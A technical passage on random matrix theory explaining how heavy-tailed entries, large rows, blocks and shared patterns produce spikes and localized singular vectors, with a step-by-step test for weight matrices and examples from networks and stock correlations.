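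*Financial Applications of Random Matrix Theory* (2009) points out that convergence is also slow when the tail exponent μ is below 4. The ratio of the largest entry to the spectral edge grows as N^(2/μ − 1/2). With μ = 3.5, increasing N from 1,000 to 1,000,000 multiplies this ratio by only 1.6. The theorem gives complete localization in the limit, but the top eigenvector of a matrix of practical size can have much of its mass spread over thousands of coordinates.

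Such partial localization also appeared in the simulations that confirmed the planted-entry formula for the IPR. Those matrices had μ = 4, so the same distribution produced some matrices with a localized top eigenvector and some without. Biroli and colleagues found similar results for other values of μ. The tail exponent thus affects how often large entries occur, but when a matrix has a large entry, the size of that entry determines how localized the top eigenvector is.

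### Large entries that share a row or column

Each of the very largest entries produces its own spike, because these entries almost never share a row. Smaller entries above the threshold may not. Soshnikov's proof depends on the largest entries being in different rows, but its first version used too low a cutoff for the size above which no row has two entries. *Poisson Statistics for the Largest Eigenvalues in Random Matrix Ensembles* (Soshnikov, 2005) corrected the cutoff to roughly the three-quarter power of the largest entry.

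Entries closer to the threshold can share a row. In a symmetric N by N matrix with μ above 2, a row has about N^(1 − μ/2) entries above the threshold on average, so the probability that it has two is about N^(2 − μ). Biroli and colleagues give this as the number of such rows, but it is the fraction of rows. The number is N times larger, or about N^(3 − μ). For μ between 2 and 3, the number of rows with two such entries therefore grows with N even though their fraction shrinks.

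Two entries in the same row can also produce a spike together when each is too small to produce one alone, as in the earlier example with two entries of 60σ. In the 4,096 by 11,008 matrix with Student's t entries and μ = 3, about 89 entries exceed 60σ, and on average about one row contains two of them by chance.

A row with two large entries can mislead someone looking for a single responsible weight. Suppose a row contains entries of 100 and 90. Setting the 100 to zero leaves the 90, which still exceeds the threshold, so the spike moves towards the edge but doesn't disappear, even though the two weights together explain all of it.

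Heiny and Mikosch (2016), in *Eigenvalues and eigenvectors of heavy-tailed sample covariance matrices*, show that the sum of squares of a whole row approximates each of the largest squared singular values better than the square of one large entry does. The row sums were much more accurate in simulations with 200 rows, 1,000 columns and μ = 1.6. In the limit, both approximations work if the dimensions grow in proportion, and the left singular vectors concentrate on single rows.

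The single-entry approximation can fail when one dimension is much larger than the other. For μ = 3, it requires the shorter side to grow faster than the square root of the longer one. Otherwise the ordinary entries of a long row add too much to its sum of squares to be neglected next to the largest entry. The position formula for a planted entry includes this contribution, so it works better for very wide or very tall matrices.

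In sparse matrices, a row can stand out without containing any unusually large entry. In *Eigenvalue spectral tails and localization properties of asymmetric networks* (2025), Valigi, Baron and colleagues studied random networks in which some nodes, called hubs, have many more connections than others. The eigenvectors of the extreme eigenvalues concentrate on these hubs and decay exponentially away from them.

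### Below μ = 2, the noise bulk has no edge

If μ is below 2, the entries have infinite variance, so there is no finite σ to put into the Marchenko-Pastur law. The spectrum has a different limiting shape, with a tail that extends to infinity, so there is no upper edge that a singular value could exceed to count as a spike. In a symmetric n by n matrix, typical eigenvalues are of order n^(1/μ) and the largest are of order n^(2/μ), with no clear gap between them.

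Cizeau and Bouchaud introduced these matrices in 1994 and predicted that, for μ below 1, eigenvectors in the body of the spectrum are also localized beyond a certain eigenvalue. Physicists call this boundary a mobility edge because an electron in a disordered material can move freely when its energy is on one side of it and is trapped when its energy is on the other.

For μ between 1 and 2, Bordenave and Guionnet (2012), in *Localization and delocalization of eigenvectors for heavy-tailed random matrices*, proved that nearly all eigenvectors are so spread out that even their largest coordinate shrinks to zero. This contradicted part of Cizeau and Bouchaud's prediction but is consistent with Soshnikov's theorem, because the few largest eigenvalues lie far beyond the body of the spectrum and their eigenvectors are still localized.

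When μ is below 1, the average absolute value of an entry is infinite, and localization extends to eigenvectors with typical eigenvalues. Bordenave and Guionnet proved a weak form of localization for μ below 2/3, showing that eigenvectors with large enough eigenvalues have most of their mass on a vanishing share of the coordinates, though that share may still contain many coordinates. In a later paper, *Delocalization at small energy for heavy-tailed random matrices* (2016), they proved that eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are spread out.

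These results left a gap between the two regions. Aggarwal, Bordenave and Lopatto (2022), in *Mobility Edge for Lévy Matrices*, closed it for μ close to 0 or 1 by proving that a single boundary separates spread-out vectors from localized ones. As μ rises towards 1, the boundary moves out to infinity in proportion to 1/(1 − μ), which is consistent with the absence of a mobility edge for μ between 1 and 2. For other values of μ below 1, they derived the equation for the boundary but did not prove that it has only one solution, though numerical work by others suggests that it does.

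In a matrix with such extreme tails, ordinary singular values can also have localized vectors. Localization therefore doesn't indicate that a singular value is exceptional, and the usual comparison between a few spikes and a bulk of random vectors no longer works.

Non-symmetric matrices can also have eigenvectors that are neither localized nor fully spread out. Wardak and Gong (2022), in *Extended Anderson Criticality in Heavy-Tailed Neural Networks*, found such eigenvectors, with structure at many scales, in model networks of neurons with random connections and μ between 1 and 2. These eigenvectors describe small changes in the network's activity and come from a matrix that combines the weights with the neurons' responses, so the result doesn't directly apply to singular vectors of the weights.

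### Heavy-tailed entries and heavy-tailed spectra

"Heavy-tailed" can describe the entries of a matrix or its singular values, and neither implies the other. For μ between 2 and 4, the entries are heavy-tailed but the bulk of the singular values still follows the Marchenko-Pastur law in the limit. The singular values that don't follow it are a vanishing fraction of the spectrum. In the earlier example, with Student's t entries and μ = 3, there are about 35 of them out of 4,096.

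The opposite case is a matrix with random singular vectors and singular values drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. Each singular component spreads over the whole matrix, so even a huge singular value adds only a little to each entry. No entry stands out, and every singular vector has an IPR near the value expected for a random vector.

*Local Tail Statistics of Heavy-Tailed Random Matrix Ensembles with Unitary Invariance* (Kieburg and Monteleone, 2021) includes the inverse of a Gaussian matrix among its examples. Inversion turns the smallest singular values into the largest, which gives the spectrum a power-law tail, but the singular vectors still point in random directions. When Kieburg and Monteleone added up many independent matrices built this way, the largest eigenvalues approached Poisson statistics, as they do for matrices with heavy-tailed entries. Poisson statistics among the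 largest eigenvalues are therefore not evidence of localization, which can only be tested by examining the eigenvectors.

Correlations between entries can also enlarge the top eigenvalue without localizing its eigenvector. *Bulk Phase Transition and Edge Behavior in Temporally Correlated Random Matrices* (2026) describes a model in which the largest eigenvalue grows without limit as the matrix gets larger. In simulations, the IPR of the top eigenvector stayed close to 3/N, the value for a random direction, at every size tested. A heavy-tailed matrix of independent entries could have an equally large top eigenvalue, but its top eigenvector would be concentrated on one or two coordinates.

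## How to run the test on a single matrix

Testing the spikes of a weight matrix requires only its entries, not the training data or earlier versions of the network.

1. Compute the singular value decomposition, estimate the noise level σ, and list the singular values clearly above σ(√n + √m).
2. Put spikes with nearly equal singular values into one group.
3. For each spike, compute the IPR of the left and right singular vectors and note their largest coordinates.
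4. Compare each IPR with the values that random vectors of the same length have.
5. Find the entries that contribute most to the spike, set them to zero and decompose the matrix again. This is the deletion check.
6. Shuffle all the entries of the original matrix, decompose it again and see whether a similar spike appears. This is the shuffle check.
7. Look up the combination of results in the decision table below.

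The examples again use a 4,096 by 11,008 matrix with σ = 0.02. Its noise bulk ends at 3.38, and a planted entry of 150σ produces a spike at 3.98.

### Finding the spikes

The standard deviation of all the entries is a poor estimate of σ because it includes whatever training has added. The median singular value is safer to use because a few spikes barely change it. Dividing it by the median singular value of a Gaussian matrix with the same shape and standard deviation 1 estimates σ. For square n by n noise, the median is about 0.81σ√n, not the 1.41σ√n implied by the rule of Dewage and colleagues.

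The cutoff also needs a margin for the random variation of the largest noise singular value. In the example, 0.01 is enough, because the largest singular value exceeds 3.39 in fewer than one in a thousand pure-noise matrices of this size. A wider margin loses little information, since spikes next to the edge have mostly random vectors.

### The IPR of a random vector

The rough value of 3/n for a random vector has an exact version. Draw n independent Gaussian numbers g₁, …, gₙ with variance 1 and divide them by the length of the whole list. This gives a random unit vector v. Its direction is independent of the original length |g|, so the average of g_i⁴ is the average of v_i⁴ times the average of |g|⁴. The first of these averages is 3 and the last is n(n + 2), which gives 3/(n(n + 2)) for one coordinate. Adding up n coordinates gives

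average IPR = 3/(n + 2).

The same method, applied to the square of the IPR, gives its variance:

24(n − 1) / ((n + 2)²(n + 4)(n + 6)).

It is easier to work with n times the IPR, which has an average close to 3 and a standard deviation of about √(24/n). The standard deviation is 0.08 for n = 4,096 and 0.05 for n = 11,008.

Clark and Del Maestro (2015) derived nearly the same values for random vectors whose coordinates sum to zero in *Moments of the inverse participation ratio for the Laplacian*. They compared these values with the eigenvectors of thousands of random networks in which every node has the same number of connections. The average agreed well for networks of more than 1,000 nodes, but the variance was higher than predicted when each node had few connections. Some of those networks had eigenvectors with only two nonzero coordinates. The standard deviation formula may therefore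 give values that are too small for matrices with mostly zero entries, such as heavily pruned layers.

Testing many vectors makes it more likely that one of them looks unusual by chance. A matrix with 20 spikes has 40 vectors to test, so keeping the chance of any false alarm at 1 percent means allowing each vector a 0.025 percent chance. For n = 4,096, this puts the cutoff for n times the IPR at about 3.3. The distribution has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian, so for stricter cutoffs, simulating many random vectors is better than counting standard deviations. The singular vectors inside the bulk of the same matrix are a useful second comparison. If n times their IPR also averages well above 3, the rows or columns probably differ in scale, and the formula isn't the right baseline.

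Exceeding the cutoff shows only that a vector isn't random. Suppose its coordinates follow a Laplace distribution, which has somewhat heavier tails than a Gaussian. For n = 4,096, n times the IPR is then about 6, which is 39 standard deviations above the random average. But 1/IPR is still about 680, so no small group of coordinates dominates. With the planted entry of 150σ, n times the IPR is about 2,400 for the left vector and 4,100 for the right.

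A count of the coordinates involved is therefore more informative than a significance level. The better estimate of this count is a²/IPR, where a is the squared overlap. This includes the earlier correction for the random part of the vector. It gives 1 for a planted entry and about 10 for each side of a 10 by 10 block. No natural threshold separates localized vectors from spread-out ones, so it makes sense to report the count along with the verdict.

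### How much each entry contributes

For a singular value s with vectors u and v,

s = Σ W_ij u_i v_j,

where the sum covers all the entries of the matrix. This identity is exact, and follows from Wv = su by taking the inner product with u. It divides the spike into contributions from individual entries. The share of entry (i, j) is

W_ij u_i v_j / s.

Some shares can be negative, but together they add up to 100 percent.

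The planted entry is 150σ, or 3.0. Its row accounts for 77 percent of the left vector's squared mass and its column for 61 percent of the right vector's, so u_i is 0.88 and v_j is 0.78. The entry's share of the singular value, 3.98, is 3.0 × 0.88 × 0.78 / 3.98, or about 52 percent.

The rest of the spike comes from ordinary noise entries. The shares in row i add up to exactly u_i², and those in column j to v_j². The planted entry's row therefore contributes 77 percent, including 25 percent from its 11,007 other entries. The other entries in the column contribute 9 percent, and the remainder of the matrix 14 percent. The noise in the planted row and column contributes because the singular vectors line up with it.

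The share also predicts how a small change in an entry affects the spike. If the entry's share is 52 percent, shrinking it by 1 percent lowers the spike by about 0.52 percent. Setting the entry to zero also changes u and v, so the prediction fails. The predicted fall is from 3.98 to 1.92, but the largest singular value falls only to 3.38, where the noise bulk begins.

For the largest singular value, the predicted fall is an upper limit. After the deletion, multiplying the matrix by the old u on the left and the old v on the right gives s × (1 − share). The new largest singular value is the maximum of this product over all pairs of unit vectors, so it can't be lower than s × (1 − share). An entry can therefore remove the top spike only if its share is at least (s − edge)/s. The same limit applies to the combined share of several entries. For lower spikes, it holds approximately, provided the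 entries have little weight in the spikes above.

The table applies this limit to planted entries of different sizes.

| Size of the entry | Spike | Share of the entry | Share needed to reach the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90σ | 3.392 | 9% | 0.4% |
| 100σ | 3.442 | 19% | 1.8% |
| 150σ | 3.980 | 52% | 15% |
| 300σ | 6.499 | 85% | 48% |

Deleting the entry removes the spike in all four cases, although the entry's share is only 9 percent in the first. A fixed rule, such as attributing the spike to an entry if its share exceeds half, would miss the first two cases. The share has to be compared with the spike's height above the edge.

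Passing this limit doesn't prove that the spike comes from that entry alone. In the earlier example of a row with entries of 100σ and 90σ, the larger entry has a share of 24 percent, more than twice the 11 percent needed, but deleting it still leaves a spike. Shares help in choosing which entries to delete, but seeing the effect of a deletion requires decomposing the matrix again.

### The deletion check

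The test sets the entry with the largest share to zero and recomputes the largest singular values. If the spike is still there, the test recomputes the shares and repeats the step. The result is the number of entries that have to be set to zero before the spike disappears. Any spike will disappear if enough entries are set to zero, so this number matters more than whether the spike disappears.

For the planted entry, one deletion removes the spike. In the 10 by 10 block with 15σ added throughout, each entry has a share of about 0.5 percent, and the limit gives a minimum of 29 deletions. When the pattern covers a whole row, no single entry matters much, but deleting the row removes the spike.

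Individual entries should be deleted before whole rows, because deleting a row that contains a single planted entry also removes the spike that entry causes, which would hide the difference between these cases. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen entries is a useful control and should leave the spike almost unchanged.

### The shuffle check

After shuffling, a planted entry is still surrounded by noise, so it produces a spike of about the same height, with its vectors concentrated on a different row and column. A large row's spike disappears because shuffling scatters the row's entries. In the example of a row with an extra 1.43σ per entry, the 11,008 slightly enlarged entries are spread over 45 million positions and raise the overall variance by about 0.05 percent.

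In *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, Prakash and Martin (2026) use shuffling as a test by itself. They shuffle a weight matrix, fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to its spectrum and count the eigenvalues that exceed the fitted edge by more than the expected random fluctuations. They call these eigenvalues correlation traps, a name they credit to *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025). The software they use, WeightWatcher, estimates the noise variance by fitting the bulk of the spectrum, as *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) describes. In small matrices this is better than using the variance of all the entries, because one large entry can inflate that variance. In a 200 by 200 matrix, a single entry of 50σ raises it by 6 percent and the calculated edge by 3 percent.

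*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* proves that an entry above σ(√n + √m) always puts a singular value outside the bulk after shuffling, because the largest singular value is at least as large as the length of any column, and so at least as large as any entry. The paper gives σ(√n + √m) as the detachment threshold, but the threshold is actually σ(nm)^(1/4). In the example, the entry of 150σ is below the 169σ that the proof requires, but its spike still survives shuffling.

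Spread-out patterns can also survive shuffling if they consist of a shift in the average weight, because shuffling doesn't change the average. In the earlier 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with 0.1 added to every entry, the spike stays at 110 however often we shuffle. Prakash and Martin make the same point with the Curie-Weiss model of a magnet, whose matrix has equal entries everywhere, giving it one large eigenvalue and a perfectly spread-out eigenvector.

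Subtracting the average from every entry before shuffling removes this ambiguity. If the spike disappears, it came from the shift. You can also recognize such a spike from its vectors, because nearly all their coordinates have the same sign and similar size.

Two large entries can land in the same row by chance, so it is best to repeat the shuffle, perhaps 20 times. Shuffling each row separately is also useful because it preserves every row's norm but breaks up any pattern across the columns. A spike caused by one large row survives the row-by-row shuffle but not the full shuffle.

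A matrix can contain both large entries and shared patterns, so a spike in the shuffled matrix doesn't by itself show which of the original spikes survived. If the new spike's eigenvector is localized, its largest component points to a particular matrix entry. Tracing that entry back to its position in the original matrix identifies the original spike.

### Reading the results

The table combines the vectors with the two checks. "Survives" means that a comparable spike appears after shuffling without first subtracting the average.

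| Left vector | Right vector | Full shuffle | Deletion needed to remove the spike | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One row | One column | Survives | One entry | Single large entry |
| One row | A few columns | Disappears or weakens | One or more entries in the row | Several large entries in one row |
| One row | Spread out | Disappears | Most of the row | Large row |
| Spread out | One column | Disappears | Most of the column | Large column |
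| A small set of rows | A small set of columns | Disappears | Much of the block | Small block |
| Spread out | Spread out | Disappears | No small set of entries | Spread-out pattern |
| Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Survives | No small set of entries | Shift in the average weight |

Real matrices can fall between these cases. Two entries of 75σ in the same row have a combined strength of 106σ and produce a spike at 3.48. Deleting either entry removes the spike, which suggests a single large entry, but shuffling also removes it because the entries move to different rows and each alone is below the threshold. The spike depends on both the sizes of the entries and their positions.

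A row can also be large overall and contain an extreme entry. Suppose a row has an entry of 100σ, and the extra values along the rest of the row have a combined strength of 110σ. The spike lies at 3.96. Deleting the entry lowers it to 3.52, and shuffling leaves a spike at 3.44. The left vector is concentrated on the row, while the right vector has 27 percent of its squared mass on one column and the rest spread out. Neither source alone explains the spike, and the verdict should include the intermediate values.

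For weak spikes, the deletion check is more reliable than the IPR. The uncorrected IPR alone would make the 90σ entry look like a small block.

### Spikes with nearly equal singular values

The mixing of vectors described earlier is a rotation. If two singular values are equal, rotating the two left vectors within their plane and the two right vectors within theirs by the same angle gives an equally valid decomposition. When the singular values are nearly equal, small noise determines the angle.

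When two entries of 150σ are planted in different rows and columns, an angle of 45 degrees halves the left IPR to 0.30 and the right IPR to 0.19. Each spike then appears to involve two rows and two columns, and each entry's share drops from 52 to 26 percent.

The remedy is to examine the vectors of both spikes together. For a group of k left vectors, the weight of row i is

h_i = the sum of u_i² over the k vectors.

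The weights add up to k, and rotating the vectors within the group doesn't change them. In the example, two rows each have a weight of 0.77 at any angle. The same sum over the right vectors gives the column weights. Rotation also doesn't change the sum of an entry's contributions W_ij u_i v_j over the group.

A single number for the concentration of the whole group is

(h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²)/k.

With one vector, this is the ordinary IPR. For the two planted entries it gives 0.59, the value each vector would have without mixing. The average for k random perpendicular vectors is (k + 2)/(n + 2), which is 3/(n + 2) when k is 1.

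Mixing can also combine different kinds of spikes. If one planted entry and one spread-out pattern have the same strength, both left vectors can have an IPR of about 0.15, so each spike looks partly localized. In the row weights, one row has 0.77 and the remaining weight is spread thinly over the other rows. Deleting the entry leaves one spike, with spread-out vectors.

For two planted entries in this matrix, the mixing angle is very roughly 0.7σ divided by the difference between the entries. If the entries differ by 10σ, the spikes are about 0.14 apart and the typical angle is 4 degrees, which lowers the IPR by about 1 percent. In this example, it is reasonable to group spikes that are less than about 0.14 apart. In matrices with many spikes close together, the groups can become large, and the verdict then applies to the group rather than to individual spikes.

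### Other ways to measure concentration

Martin and Mahoney propose three other measures, all lower for more localized vectors. The participation ratio divides the vector's Euclidean norm by the fourth root of the sum of its entries' fourth powers. For a unit vector this equals IPR^(−1/4), so it ranks vectors by localization in the same order as the IPR but on a much narrower scale. A vector with a single nonzero entry gives 1, and a random vector with 4,096 entries gives about 6.

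The localization ratio is the sum of the coordinates' absolute values divided by the largest of them. It is very sensitive to a single large coordinate, but it also varies more by chance because it depends on one extreme value. Vector entropy measures how evenly the coordinates' values spread over the bins of a histogram. One huge coordinate among 4,096 adds one count to one bin, so the choice of bins largely determines whether the entropy changes.

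The simplest measure is the largest squared coordinate, M. The IPR always lies between M² and M. Unlike the IPR, M identifies the row or column responsible, but it can't distinguish a vector with one large coordinate from a vector with ten equally large ones.

A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the whole distribution of a vector's coordinates with a Gaussian. Its statistic is the largest gap between the observed and predicted cumulative distributions. Because the coordinates of a unit vector aren't fully independent, *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022) calibrated the test by simulation. In the first hidden layer of an image classifier, the test found that singular vectors deviated clearly from the Gaussian when their singular values were above 2.3, which was about 14 percent of the total. The bulk fitted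 by the Marchenko-Pastur law ended at around 2.

The next table gives typical values of the measures for four vectors of length 4,096. The second vector has 5 percent of its squared mass on one coordinate. In the third, a tenth of the coordinates are three times the usual size. The fourth is random except for a constant part that holds 10 percent of the squared mass.

| Vector | n × IPR | Largest squared coordinate | Localization ratio | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects randomness |
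|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.0 | 0.4% | 870 | No |
| One huge coordinate | 13 | 5% | 220 | Usually not |
| Many moderately large coordinates | 8.3 | 1% | 420 | Yes |
| Small constant part | 3.0 | 0.4% | 870 | Yes |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test usually misses the second vector because one coordinate shifts the cumulative distribution by only 1/4,096. (If that coordinate held most of the squared mass, the test would detect the vector because the other coordinates would be much smaller than expected.) The IPR detects the second and third vectors but doesn't distinguish them well, while the largest coordinate does. Only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects the fourth, which isn't localized at all. The IPR and the largest coordinates together are the most useful for tracing a spike to its source. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test checks more broadly whether a vector is random.

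A vector that passes all these tests can still contain something the network learned. When Staats and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels, the networks stored much of what they memorized in intermediate singular values, whose vectors looked random.

Thamm and colleagues make two choices that are reasonable for surveying a whole spectrum but can mislead in a test of individual spikes. They average the IPR over 15 neighbouring singular vectors, which would reduce a single value of 0.59 to about 0.04. They also analyze only the vectors on the shorter side of each matrix. In the example, these are the left vectors, whose IPR is the same whether a spike comes from a large row or a single large entry.

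### Separating large entries from shared patterns

Robust PCA, a related problem in statistics, is to split a matrix into a low-rank part and a sparse part, in which most entries are zero. A single large entry makes the problem ambiguous, because a matrix with one nonzero entry is both low-rank and sparse. Candès and co-authors, and separately Chandrasekaran and co-authors, proved that the two parts can be recovered exactly under conditions that exclude such cases.

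One of these conditions is incoherence, which requires the singular vectors of the low-rank part to be spread out. For a group of k vectors of length n, the incoherence parameter μ is n/k times the largest row weight (defined above). It is 1 if all rows have the same weight, and n/k if one row has a weight of 1. For a single vector, μ is n times the largest squared coordinate. The IPR can't exceed μ/n, so a low μ guarantees a low IPR. Even a random vector of length 4,096 typically has a μ of about 14, because its largest squared coordinate is well above the average.

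*On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) applies this idea to the keys in attention layers, the vectors that determine how strongly other tokens attend to each token. It reports an incoherence parameter near 1.5 in 16 models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, and connects this to the IPR of the singular vectors of the attention scores. The coordinates of those vectors are positions in the text, so the result shows that the patterns in the attention scores are spread over many tokens. It doesn't rule out localized singular vectors in the weight matrices.

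The theorems on robust PCA also restrict where the nonzero entries of the sparse part can lie, so that they don't form a low-rank pattern. A single row filled with large entries satisfies neither condition. It has rank one but a localized left singular vector, and although most of the matrix is zero, the nonzero entries fill an entire row. The theorems therefore don't guarantee which part robust PCA will put it in, whereas comparing the left and right IPRs identifies it directly.

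## Networks and markets: data in which the cause of a spike is known

Unlike trained weight matrices, some kinds of data let us compare a spike with facts known from other sources, such as the communities in a network or the industries of a set of companies. Researchers have used eigenvector localization on such data since the 1990s, so we can check when a localized vector is an artefact and when it contains real information.

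### A hub that hides two communities

Blogs about US politics link mostly to blogs with the same political outlook, so their network has two communities. Newman (2013), in *Spectral methods for network community detection and graph partitioning*, looked for them using the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever a link joins two blogs and a 0 elsewhere. He divided each entry by the square root of the product of the two blogs' degrees (their numbers of links), then examined the eigenvectors of the rescaled matrix. The top eigenvector depends only on the degrees. The second should separate the communities, with positive coordinates for one and negative for the other.

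This worked for a social network of dolphins and for a network of books about politics, but not for the blogs. The blog network's second eigenvector had very large coordinates at a few of the blogs with the most links and small, apparently random ones everywhere else. It did not correlate with political outlook. The third eigenvector closely approximated the accepted division.

Hubs can do this in the plain adjacency matrix. If a hub has q neighbours and there are no other links, the top eigenvalue is √q. Its eigenvector puts half of its squared mass on the hub and spreads the other half over the neighbours, so its IPR is just above 0.25. Adding the rest of the network can't lower the top eigenvalue, so any network containing a hub with 400 links has a top eigenvalue of at least 20, whether or not it has communities. A hub corresponds to a large row and the matching column, in which no single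 entry has to be large.

### Penalizing localized eigenvectors

Zhang (2016), in *Robust Spectral Detection of Global Structures in the Data*, used the inverse participation ratio to suppress localized eigenvectors automatically. His method, the X-Laplacian, adds a diagonal matrix X to the data matrix A and adjusts X step by step.

1. Set X to zero.
2. Compute the leading eigenvectors of A + X, as many as there are groups to find.
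3. Choose the one with the largest IPR and call it v.
4. If its IPR is below 5/n, stop. Otherwise subtract 10v_i² from each diagonal entry X_ii and return to step 2.

To a first approximation, each round lowers the eigenvalue of v by 10 times the IPR of v. If n is 10,000, the eigenvalue of a hub's eigenvector with an IPR of 0.25 falls by about 2.5, while that of an evenly spread vector falls by about 0.001. The approximation assumes small changes, which is doubtful for a vector as localized as the hub's, but the method doesn't depend on the exact size of each step because it recomputes the eigenvectors after every round.

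Trimming, an older remedy, sets the rows and columns of high-degree nodes to zero. This also discards the information in those nodes' links, which the X-Laplacian keeps.

Zhang tested the method on random networks with planted groups, so the correct grouping was known. Each network had 10,000 nodes in two groups, with an average of three links per node. The difficulty of recovering the groups depends on the ratio of the link probability between groups to the link probability within them. Above a ratio of about 0.27, no method can recover anything about the groups. The plain adjacency matrix stopped working well at about 0.1, but the X-Laplacian worked up to the theoretical limit.

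He then added ten cliques, each of which joined ten nodes chosen at random, regardless of group, to one another. Every competing spectral method in this test, including some designed for sparse networks, failed above a ratio of 0.15, while the X-Laplacian still reached the original limit. On the political blogs, the X-Laplacian misclassified 50 of 1,222 blogs, compared with 83 for the plain adjacency matrix.

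The method also helped fill in a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 3 from a small number of known entries, again with added cliques. When an average of at least 18 entries per row were known, the result was accurate in all 100 trials, which neither of the two competing methods achieved.

The method's main assumption is that localized eigenvectors reflect local accidents and spread-out ones reflect the structure of interest. These tests support the method only where that assumption holds, and Zhang's synthetic data satisfy it by construction. The cutoff of 5/n is also strict, since a random vector has an IPR of about 3/n.

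An eigenvector can miss a network's group structure even when it is not localized. Kawamoto and Kabashima (2015), in *Limitations in the spectral method for graph partitioning*, analyzed networks in which every node has the same number of links, so there are no hubs. When these networks were sparse, the standard spectral methods they studied stopped detecting the planted groups well before the theoretical limit.

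### Hubs and dense cores

A top eigenvector can also concentrate on a group of nodes with many links to one another. Pastor-Satorras and Castellano (2015), in *Distinct types of eigenvector localization in networks*, compared the two cases in random power-law networks, where the share of nodes with degree q falls as q^(−γ).

The top eigenvector concentrates on the largest hub when γ is above 2.5, and on the network's densest core when γ is below 2.5. The core is the last group of nodes left after repeatedly removing nodes with one link until none remain, then doing the same for nodes with two links, and so on. In the simulations, the core held more than half of the eigenvector's squared mass, although its share of the nodes shrank towards zero as the networks grew.

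As the number of nodes N grows, the IPR settles at a constant if the eigenvector is localized on a hub, but falls as N^(−(3−γ)/2) if it is localized on a core. With γ = 2.1, a core's IPR is about 8 times lower in a network 100 times larger, whereas the IPR of a fully spread-out vector would be 100 times lower. It can take a very large network for the hub to dominate. With γ = 2.8, the hub held little of the mass in networks of fewer than a million nodes and dominated only above ten million.

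A real network has only one size, so Pastor-Satorras and Castellano also used a second test. A hub raises its neighbours' scores in the top eigenvector, and their scores raise the hub's in turn. The non-backtracking matrix removes this feedback by excluding paths that immediately return along the link they came from. If the IPR drops sharply with this matrix, the localization came from a hub. If it came from a dense core, the IPR hardly changes, because many other paths connect the same nodes.

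| Network | Nodes | Top eigenvalue | √(largest degree) | 1/IPR | IPR without backtracking, relative to before | Likely location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon products bought together | 403,394 | 57 | 52 | 11 | 0.06 | Hub |
| Internet routing | 10,790 | 60 | 48 | 15 | 0.24 | Hub |
| Physics co-authors | 12,006 | 245 | 22 | 257 | 1.00 | Dense core |
| Film actors | 81,860 | 817 | 62 | 1,563 | 1.00 | Dense core |

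In the hub cases, the top eigenvalue is close to the square root of the largest degree, as the calculation for a single hub predicts. The results were unclear for other networks in the study, such as a set of university web pages.

All four vectors in the table have an IPR at least 15 times the random level, so a test for randomness would flag them all. The co-author result may come from a single paper. If about 250 people sign one paper, they form a clique with a top eigenvalue of about 250 and an IPR of about 1/250, close to the values in the table. The vector would then correctly identify a group of people who worked together, but we could learn little from it about collaboration in the rest of the field.

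### Spikes from one extreme return

Stock returns (roughly, percentage price changes) form a matrix with one row per stock and one column per time interval. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are this matrix's squared singular values divided by the number of columns, and the eigenvectors are its left singular vectors. According to Biroli and colleagues, daily returns have tail exponents between about 3 and 5, which includes the boundary at μ = 4.

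Biroli and colleagues calculated the effect of extreme returns alone in 500 independent series of 1,000 returns each, with standard deviation 1 and tail exponent μ = 3. The noise spectrum ends at (1 + √0.5)² = 2.914, and a single return must exceed 500,000^(1/4), or about 27, to produce a spike. The largest of the 500,000 returns is of order 500,000^(1/3), or about 79. The position formula for a planted entry then gives a top eigenvalue of about 8. They describe such eigenvalues as having no information content, since the series are independent.

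The eigenvector would reveal this. By the overlap formulas, about 91 percent of its squared mass lies on one stock, and 85 percent of the matching time vector's squared mass lies on one interval. The value of 8 is a rough estimate because it omits the amplitude of the tail. With Student's t returns, the largest return is typically about 60, which gives a top eigenvalue of about 5.2, and about 11 returns would exceed the threshold.

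### Eigenvectors that identify industries

Real stocks also move together, which produces a different kind of spike. Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues computed the correlations between the 1,000 largest US stocks from 6,448 half-hourly returns in 1994 and 1995 in *Universal and non-universal properties of cross-correlations in financial time series* (1999). A longer study of the same data followed in *A Random Matrix Approach to Cross-Correlations in Financial Data* (Plerou, Gopikrishnan and colleagues, 2001). In these data, the noise edge was at 1.94 and the largest eigenvalue was about 50.

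The eigenvector of that largest eigenvalue had a 1/IPR of about 600, and nearly all its coordinates had the same sign. The returns of a portfolio weighted by these coordinates had a correlation of 0.85 with those of the S&P 500, a standard index of the US market. The vector therefore represents the market as a whole.

The other eigenvectors above the edge had IPRs 4 to 5 times the random level, which the 1999 paper interpreted as groups of about 50 companies. To identify these groups, Plerou and colleagues removed the market's influence from each stock by regression and recomputed the correlations. One eigenvector then contained about 300 stocks with large market values. Most of the others had their largest coordinates on companies from the same or related industries, including electronics and computers, banking, oil and gas, car makers, drug makers and paper. Another eigenvector mixed telecommunications,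 metal mining and banking companies that all did significant business in Latin America.

These vectors are much more concentrated than random ones but contain real information, so they are the main counterexample to treating a localized vector as spurious. The X-Laplacian would penalize them at its default cutoff of 5/n, because their IPRs are about 12/n to 15/n.

Stability over time is further evidence that the patterns are real. The market vector from one part of the data had an overlap of about 0.85 with the one from a year later, and the eigenvectors with the three or four largest eigenvalues remained recognizable. In daily data for 422 stocks, the top two were stable over periods as long as 20 years. A vector caused by one extreme return would disappear once that return dropped out of the sample. The eigenvectors closer to the noise edge were less stable, as expected if they contain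 more noise.

The most localized eigenvectors were at the other end of the spectrum. Some with the smallest eigenvalues, around 0.25, had IPRs as high as 0.35. The IPR correctly showed that only a few companies were involved, but not how they were related. The 2001 paper found that these companies were the most strongly correlated pairs in the sample, such as Texas Instruments and Micron Technology, with a correlation of 0.64, whereas the 1999 paper had suggested that they were uncorrelated. The correlation matrix of two stocks with correlation c has eigenvalues 1 + c and 1 − c, and the smaller one belongs to the difference between the two stocks.

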